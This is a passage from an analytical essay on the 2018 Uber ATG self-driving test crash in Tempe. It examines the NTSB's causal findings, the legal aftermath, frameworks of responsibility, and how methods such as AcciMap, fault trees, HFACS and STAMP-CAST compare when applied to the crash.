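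The recommendations are the best defence of the NTSB's approach. The NTSB addressed all six to organisations, and none was about making operators concentrate harder. They almost reverse the order of the causal statement. The operator comes first among the causes but received no recommendation, while Arizona comes last and received two. ATG received only one, partly because it had already changed so much and partly because the NTSB was also concerned about the many other companies testing such cars.

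The NTSB's summary is further evidence that the report is closer to a systems account than its probable cause suggests. The summary lists two safety issues, ATG's inadequate safety culture and the need for risk management requirements for testing on public roads.

Vice Chairman Landsberg filed his separate statement six days after the NTSB adopted the report. He agreed with the result but rejected the word "accident", arguing that everything about the crash was predictable except its exact time and place. He cited "automation complacency" to explain why the operator looked at a phone so often, pointing to the operator's 73 trips on the route. Green mistakenly attributes this passage to the NTSB rather than to Landsberg alone.

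Landsberg then applied the same term to ATG, which had removed the second person when testing seemed to be going well. This extension is useful because managers can also relax after a run of good results. But the term doesn't fully explain either case, because it leaves out what feedback the operator and the managers each had.

### What happened in law

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash. The company did not admit liability and preferred to say it had "resolved" the matter, according to Ryan and colleagues. They see the settlement as a missed opportunity to test in court who is liable when an AI-based system contributes to a death.

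The criminal case took more than five years. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, stepped aside because their office had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving. Yavapai County took over the review. In March 2019 its attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and returned the case to Maricopa County for further investigation of the operator's conduct. A grand jury there indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of probation.

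Because of the plea, no jury had to decide which phone she had been looking at, what she believed about the brakes, or whether the way ATG designed her job reduced her guilt.

The dates limit how much the NTSB's causal wording can have mattered:

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Civil settlement with Herzberg's husband and daughter | March 2018 |
| Tempe police call the crash "entirely avoidable" | June 2018 |
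| Prosecutors decline to charge Uber | March 2019 |
| NTSB adopts its probable cause | November 2019 |
| Grand jury indicts the operator | 2020 |
| Operator pleads guilty | July 2023 |

The wording of the NTSB's statement cannot have caused the settlement or the decision not to charge Uber, because both came first. The wording could have influenced the indictment, but prosecutors were already considering a case against the operator, and the police had faulted her more than a year earlier. A transcript of the grand jury hearing would show whether prosecutors relied on the statement.

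The law prohibits the use of NTSB reports in civil actions for damages, but the notice in the NTSB report mentions no such rule for criminal cases. A prosecutor could quote the probable cause, and the defence could quote the finding that distraction is a typical effect of complacency, as the operator's lawyers essentially did.

The wording may have had more effect on public opinion. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving one group of readers the NTSB's statement and another the same facts with ATG's failures first, then asking both groups who was responsible.

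### Four kinds of responsibility

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word, "responsible", for several different things. Ryan and colleagues separate four senses:

- **Role responsibility** covers the tasks and duties that come with a position.
- **Causal responsibility** means having helped to bring something about.
- **Legal responsibility** means owing compensation or facing a court order or punishment.
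- **Moral responsibility** means deserving praise or blame.

The model links an actor to an occurrence (a decision, action or omission). The first step is to map who had which task before the crash. The second is to mark how each task went wrong, using words such as "late" or "insufficient". In Tempe, the ADS's warning was late, and both the operator's monitoring and ATG's risk analysis were insufficient. The table adapts the results of this analysis and gives the legal outcomes more fully.

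| Actor | Role | Causal contribution | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Watch for hazards and take over | Yes | Guilty plea to endangerment |
| ADS | Warn of a collision | Yes | None possible, as it is not a legal person |
| ATG | Assess risks, monitor operators, maintain a safety culture | Yes | No criminal charge; no court ruling on civil liability |
| Regulators and lawmakers | Oversee testing | Yes | None |
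| Herzberg | No task in the model | Yes | None |

All five contributed to the crash, but only the operator received a penalty. Ryan and colleagues warn that the person nearest to an AI-based system can become a "liability sink", taking the blame for outputs they did not create and may not understand. The term only partly fits the Tempe case. The operator took on risk from a design she had not chosen, and no one at ATG faced charges. But prosecutors charged her over her own inattention, not simply because the software had failed. The term would fit better if she had been watching the road and had reacted a moment too late.

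In their model, Ryan and colleagues list no professional standard that applied to ATG's monitoring of its operators, although the 2015 SAE guidelines covered operator training and oversight. Their table of responsibilities also omits Volvo and the city of Tempe, probably because they based it on the NTSB's findings, which have the same omissions.

Ryan and colleagues' moral judgements of ATG are also debatable. They hold the company morally responsible for its safety culture but only causally responsible for its poor risk analysis, because pressure to deliver may have made the analysis less than fully voluntary. This reasoning makes sense for an employee who fears losing a job, but it is harder to apply to a whole organisation, whose own managers pass on much of the pressure. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not trace decisions to individuals, since public sources do not name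 the people who made them.

They also favour a "just culture", in which employees can report incidents without fear of blame. In STAMP's terms, fear of punishment can cut off feedback, because an operator who expects to lose her job or face prosecution has a reason to hide a lapse. This is a good argument for protecting someone who reports a moment of inattention, but a weaker one for protecting someone who streams a show throughout a drive, since a company also needs its operators to believe that it will enforce the rule against phones.

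The four senses help show what is wrong with the probable cause. The NTSB presents it as a causal statement, but the wording describes a person who did not perform her role, so readers can easily take it as a moral or legal judgement. A purely causal statement would be that neither the ADS nor the operator braked in time and that no other safeguard was active. The NTSB could then have named both the operator's distraction and ATG's failure to guard against it as probable causes, which its rules allow. The NTSB had already identified that failure as a contribution to the crash in finding 11, so it would have needed no new evidence.

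## What other accident models find in the same crash

The NTSB's report and a CAST analysis organize much the same facts differently, and safety researchers have many other methods for doing so. A conclusion about Tempe is more likely to come from the evidence, and not from the choice of method, if more than one method leads to it.

### Eight methods and three raters

STAMP-CAST was one of the eight methods that Stanton applied to the crash for the RAC Foundation. Three others make useful comparisons:

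- In AcciMap, which Jens Rasmussen devised, the analyst places decisions and events on levels that run from government down to equipment, and draws arrows to show which influenced which.
- In a fault tree, the analyst starts from the collision and works backwards, using logic gates to show which conditions had to combine.
- In HFACS (Human Factors Analysis and Classification Scheme), the analyst sorts failures into fixed categories, from the unsafe acts of people at the front line up to the influence of their organisation.

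The remaining four methods were bow-tie diagrams, which show causes and consequences; STEP, which lays out a timeline; and FRAM and EAST-BL, which map how people and tasks depend on each other.

Stanton, Paul Salmon and Guy Walker, human factors researchers who also co-wrote the study's journal version, rated the methods on four sets of criteria. These cover the levels of society a method can address, the principles of accident causation it can represent, its scientific qualities and its practicality. The table shows some of their ratings.

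| Criterion | AcciMap | Fault tree | HFACS | STAMP-CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels covered, out of six | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Principles of causation covered, out of seven | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Evidence of reliability | Medium | High | Medium | None |
| Suitability for road crashes | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Complexity | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| Reliance on subject experts | Medium | High | Medium | High |
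| Time needed | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Ease of use | High | Medium | High | Low |

Only AcciMap and STAMP-CAST covered every level, and both suited road crashes. The raters preferred AcciMap mainly because they considered it simpler, quicker and easier to use. STAMP-CAST's one clear advantage was its built-in classification of flaws, which AcciMap lacks.

### One missing action in four diagrams

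The car's missing emergency braking illustrates these differences. Stanton included it in all eight analyses but left the ADS's own braking restrictions out of every one. The last column below is an inference about how each method could present the facts in the NTSB's final report.

| Method | Stanton's version | A corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Engineers deactivate City Safety, so automatic braking fails; this is one of three branches leading to the collision | Two conditions combine: City Safety is off, and the ADS withholds its own braking |
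| AcciMap | Engineers decide to disable City Safety, and automatic braking later cannot respond | ATG also decides to make the ADS wait, because it fears false alarms |
| HFACS | The disabled system is part of the "technological environment" | The ADS's one-second delay joins it in the same category |
| STAMP-CAST | Volvo permits the change, Uber overlooks the hazard, and a braking command is missing | Two automatic controllers share one set of brakes, with no rule for conflicting commands |

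The fault tree is the easiest to follow, but it implies some doubtful causal claims. Stanton used only AND gates, which require every input for the outcome to occur, because the analysis describes an event that happened. The tree lists three inputs to the operator's late reaction: the show on her phone, her duty to monitor Uber's tablet, and the lack of a warning. Taken literally, this means that removing the tablet would have been enough for her to react in time. The evidence does not support this, since she was looking below the tablet.

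HFACS has a different weakness. Its category of unsafe acts includes only what Herzberg and the operator did. The engineers' decision to disable City Safety appears as a condition surrounding the operator, although it was also a deliberate act. A separate entry lists Uber's failure to identify risky behaviour in its test programme. Stanton's text gives the disabling of safety systems as an example of this behaviour, but a reader who sees only the table could easily miss the connection.

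Stanton also classifies the operator's alleged viewing as a "routine" violation, which implies a habit. The published evidence about where she was looking covers only one trip, so it cannot show whether she had such a habit.

AcciMap is better for tracing the decision, because an analyst can follow it upwards to what led to it. But its arrows show only that one thing influenced another. In a CAST control diagram, the analyst has to say who could command the brakes and what information each controller had, which reveals the conflict between City Safety and the ADS. CAST is therefore the most informative of the four for this fact, provided that the analyst draws both controllers.

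### How far to trust the ratings

The criteria favoured AcciMap to some extent, because the six levels and the seven principles of causation both come from Rasmussen, who also created AcciMap. Stanton acknowledges that AcciMap's good score on the principles is unsurprising. However, the three raters do not seem to have simply favoured their own work. They gave EAST-BL, which Stanton helped to develop, low ratings for its suitability for road crashes and its practical impact.

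Some ratings are hard to reconcile with the surrounding text. The RAC Foundation report describes AcciMap's diagrams as "quite complex", yet the raters scored the method low on complexity and high on simplicity of interpretation. The AcciMap of the Tempe crash contains 39 decisions, actions and events. It may be easy to construct, but a newcomer would need some time to read it.

The raters based their practical scores partly on their own analyses of the crash with each method. But their STAMP-CAST analysis left out the detailed examination of individual controllers, which is probably the slowest part, so their judgement that the method takes a long time must come largely from experience elsewhere. That judgement is still plausible, because a full CAST analysis covers far more questions than their diagram did.

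The overall result also depends on the weight of each criterion. In the journal version, Stanton and three co-authors call reliability and validity arguably the most important scientific criteria. Fault trees scored highest on both, while AcciMap scored medium. Someone who gave these two most of the weight might prefer fault trees, even though they cover government and regulators poorly.

AcciMap was a reasonable choice for the RAC Foundation's purpose. About 1,700 people die on British roads each year, and a national body would want to combine results from many crashes to see which factors recur. Speed and ease of training matter much more for that work than for investigating a single crash as unusual as Tempe, where the main difficulty is explaining a company's decisions.

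### Would another analyst reach the same result?

A method is reliable if people who apply it to the same evidence get similar results. If they don't, a finding may depend more on the analyst than on the accident. In 2019 the raters entered "N/A" for STAMP-CAST's reliability, and the journal article explains that there was little or no evidence about the reliability of most of the eight methods.

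Four studies of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol* allow a rare direct comparison, because two used AcciMap and two used STAMP. The two STAMP studies agreed on 65 percent of the causal factors, compared with 38 percent for the two AcciMap studies. This is the opposite of what the 2019 ratings suggest. But the comparison covers only one accident and two studies per method, so different analysts could have produced a considerably different result.

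Agreement between the two methods was as low as 8 percent. Some of the disagreement may come from vocabulary, since someone has to judge whether "inadequate control action" in one study and "poor training" in another describe the same problem. Even so, the low agreement suggests that an investigator's choice of method can greatly affect which causes the report includes.

In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues compared how consistent each analyst's results were over time when using AcciMap, STAMP-CAST and a newer method called AcciNet. They found no meaningful difference between the three methods. This removes one possible reason for preferring AcciMap, but it does not show that different analysts would agree.

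The same team also studied validity, meaning whether a method's results match an outside standard. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues noted a lack of formal research on both reliability and validity, and concluded that the methods need more testing before anyone can use them with confidence. The team included all three of the 2019 raters, who recommended AcciMap.

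Only one CAST analysis of the Tempe crash is known, so nobody can yet measure how well CAST analysts would agree about it. A useful test would have several trained analysts work separately from the NTSB's final report and docket. They would probably agree on the operator, City Safety and ATG's weak supervision. Agreeing on why ATG's managers acted as they did would be harder, because the record contains much less about that.

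### Five kinds of risk

In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022), Macrae developed categories from the evidence on Tempe instead of filling in an existing diagram. Macrae, who studies organisational risk at the University of Nottingham, used 48 sources: 18 documents from the NTSB's investigation, seven from Uber and 23 press reports. Macrae intended the framework to apply to other automated systems too, such as medical chatbots and trading software.

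Macrae first labelled every relevant aspect of the crash in each source, then grouped the labels into broader concepts. Macrae moved back and forth between these two steps until the concepts accounted for all the patterns of failure in the sources, and then compared them with existing theories of accidents. The result was 24 patterns of failure in five groups:

- **Structural risks** come from connections that let a small failure spread. ATG could put new software on public roads without first passing a defined set of track tests, so a programming mistake could quickly affect how a car behaved in traffic.
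- **Organisational risks** come from weak supervision, missing expertise and gaps in regulation. This group overlaps most with the NTSB's findings.
- **Technological risks** come from what the machine can and cannot do. In the three weeks before the crash, the ADS reportedly disengaged once every one to three miles. Its braking and swerving had reportedly given one operator a mild concussion in late 2017.
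- **Epistemic risks** come from gaps in what an organisation knows. ATG reportedly took several days to review some serious near misses, disbanded a group of drivers who tested the cars in difficult situations, and paid its simulation engineers less than their colleagues.
- **Cultural risks** come from shared values and assumptions. Staff could not halt testing if they thought the cars were unsafe, and ATG was reportedly trying to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018.

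The epistemic group adds most to a control-based analysis. An analyst looking for missing feedback would note that supervisors rarely watched the recordings of operators. Macrae adds that a company can collect more feedback than its staff can study. ATG's fleet was reportedly too large for the staff who reviewed its incidents. ATG might have solved this by driving fewer miles, but not by adding cameras.

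Macrae concludes that a company should limit its testing to what it can learn from. In STAMP's terms, this would be a safety constraint on the size of the test programme. Days before the crash, a manager at ATG gave much the same advice: "do not drive the cars more than is necessary".

The groups overlap, so the same fault can count towards several patterns. The ADS's one-second delay in braking appears as a structural problem because it let the danger grow, as an organisational one because nobody told the operator about it, and as a technological one because it held back the car's response. Many of the epistemic and cultural findings depend on press reports, some of which relied on unnamed employees. Macrae calls the framework provisional and notes that some of the reporting is contested.

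Macrae argues more broadly that an organisation's culture can shape its technology. ATG overlooked warnings about its test programme and built software that discounted warnings from its own sensors. This parallel does not show that the first caused the second, because ATG had an engineering reason for the delay, and a company with an excellent safety culture might also filter out false alarms. Stronger evidence would be a record of engineers proposing a safer filter and managers rejecting it to save time.

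### Comparing several accidents

A study of one crash cannot show which patterns are typical. Read, O'Brien and colleagues (2022), in *Learning lessons for automated vehicle design*, used AcciMap to compare accidents involving automation in different forms of transport. Because they used the same method throughout, differences between the results are less likely to come from a change of method, but the comparison cannot show what AcciMap itself tends to miss.

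Read and colleagues also discuss methods for finding risks before an accident, including STPA. According to *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (Appicharla, 2024), they observe that studies using these methods have not yet covered the whole system, from the machine up to government. That gap matters for test programmes like ATG's, where someone needed to find the dangerous combination of decisions before the cars were on the road.

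### Barriers and biases

Appicharla, a safety consultant, analysed the Tempe crash with a combination of models, including the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. In that model, an accident happens when weaknesses in several defences line up. Reason distinguishes active failures by people at the front line from latent failures, which are earlier decisions by managers or designers that may do no harm for years.

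Appicharla combines this model with Rasmussen's levels and with the Management Oversight and Risk Tree, a long checklist for judging whether each safeguard was adequate. In this analysis, the moving car is a source of harmful energy, Herzberg and the operator are the vulnerable people, and the barriers range from the ADS's brakes to federal standards. Appicharla judges most of these barriers "less than adequate". The results are broadly similar to the NTSB's, although the checklist is little help in deciding which barrier mattered most.

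Appicharla's main addition is to look for errors of judgement at every level, using research by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and others. Appicharla (2025), in *From Nobel Prize(s) to Safety Risk Management*, draws nine lessons from the crash for designers of driverless trains. One concerns an "irony of automation", in which designers automate what they can and leave people the remaining tasks, even those people are bad at. ATG's designers relied on the operator in this way. Appicharla attributes their oversight to the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge risks by how easily examples come to mind.

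The description of the operator's job is convincing, but the explanation is much less so. The public record does not show what the designers were thinking. They may have considered inattentive operators and accepted the risk, or assumed that another team was dealing with it. Each possibility would call for a different remedy, and naming a bias does not show which one is true.

Appicharla also criticises the NTSB for not investigating the machine-learning software that classified objects. This is a fair criticism, because the NTSB did not say in its final report whether gaps in the training data caused the errors, why the classifications kept changing, or why the ADS never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian. If ATG had trained the software on very few images of people pushing bicycles, more varied data might have helped, though it would not have stopped the ADS discarding her earlier positions.

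### The dispute over hindsight

Outcome bias, which is closely related to hindsight bias, means judging a decision by its result rather than by how good it was at the time. If Herzberg had crossed a few seconds later, nobody would have died, but ATG's decision to put one person in each car would have been just as good or bad.

Appicharla thinks that Leveson overemphasises hindsight bias in *Engineering a Safer World*, and that this leads to too narrow a view of bias. The people who made decisions before the crash also had biases, such as overconfidence, and an investigator who worries mainly about judging them unfairly may not look for those biases.

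The risk raised in this criticism is real, but it is not a gap in CAST. Investigators using CAST have to ask what each person believed, and an overconfident belief is one possible answer. They can also follow the rule that actions usually make sense to the people who take them without approving of those actions. A manager's decision can make sense given a deadline and still be poor given the information available.

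Investigators can guard against both errors by separating what people knew before the crash from what emerged afterwards. Before the crash, ATG knew that some operators broke its phone rule, and employees had reportedly objected to operators working alone. A critic can fault managers for responding weakly to these problems without knowing that anyone later died. It takes much more hindsight to say that an engineer should have foreseen the particular sequence in which the software classified a woman pushing a bicycle.

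### Which findings depend on the model

All eight of Stanton's analyses include the operator's failure to intervene in time, the disabling of City Safety and Herzberg's crossing. Macrae, Appicharla and the NTSB also cover all three. These findings do not depend on the choice of model. But the agreement does not independently confirm the facts, because one team produced all eight analyses from the same sources, and the later authors relied heavily on the NTSB.

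The models differ more over what these facts mean. Appicharla classifies Herzberg's crossing as an active failure, while Macrae describes it as a minor disruption that the system should have been able to handle. Macrae's view is more useful to a company planning a test programme, because the company cannot control where people cross.

ATG's weak management of its operators appears in most of the analyses, although Stanton's fault tree shows only its effects, such as long shifts and an operator working alone. The analyses differ more on state and federal oversight, which appears in AcciMap, STAMP-CAST and the studies by Macrae and Appicharla, but not in Stanton's fault tree or HFACS table. An investigator who used only one of those two would have had no obvious reason to make a recommendation to Arizona.

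Among the eight analyses, only STAMP-CAST treats Volvo's permission to disable City Safety as a flaw, only Macrae makes ATG's limited capacity to learn from its tests a central issue, and only Appicharla explains the crash through biases in judgement. The NTSB's record confirms Volvo's involvement, and press reports support much of the argument about learning, but the biases are largely conjecture.

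An omission can also come from the analyst rather than the model. Stanton's fault tree and AcciMap both show that the operator was working alone, but the STAMP-CAST diagram does not, although the method can represent it.
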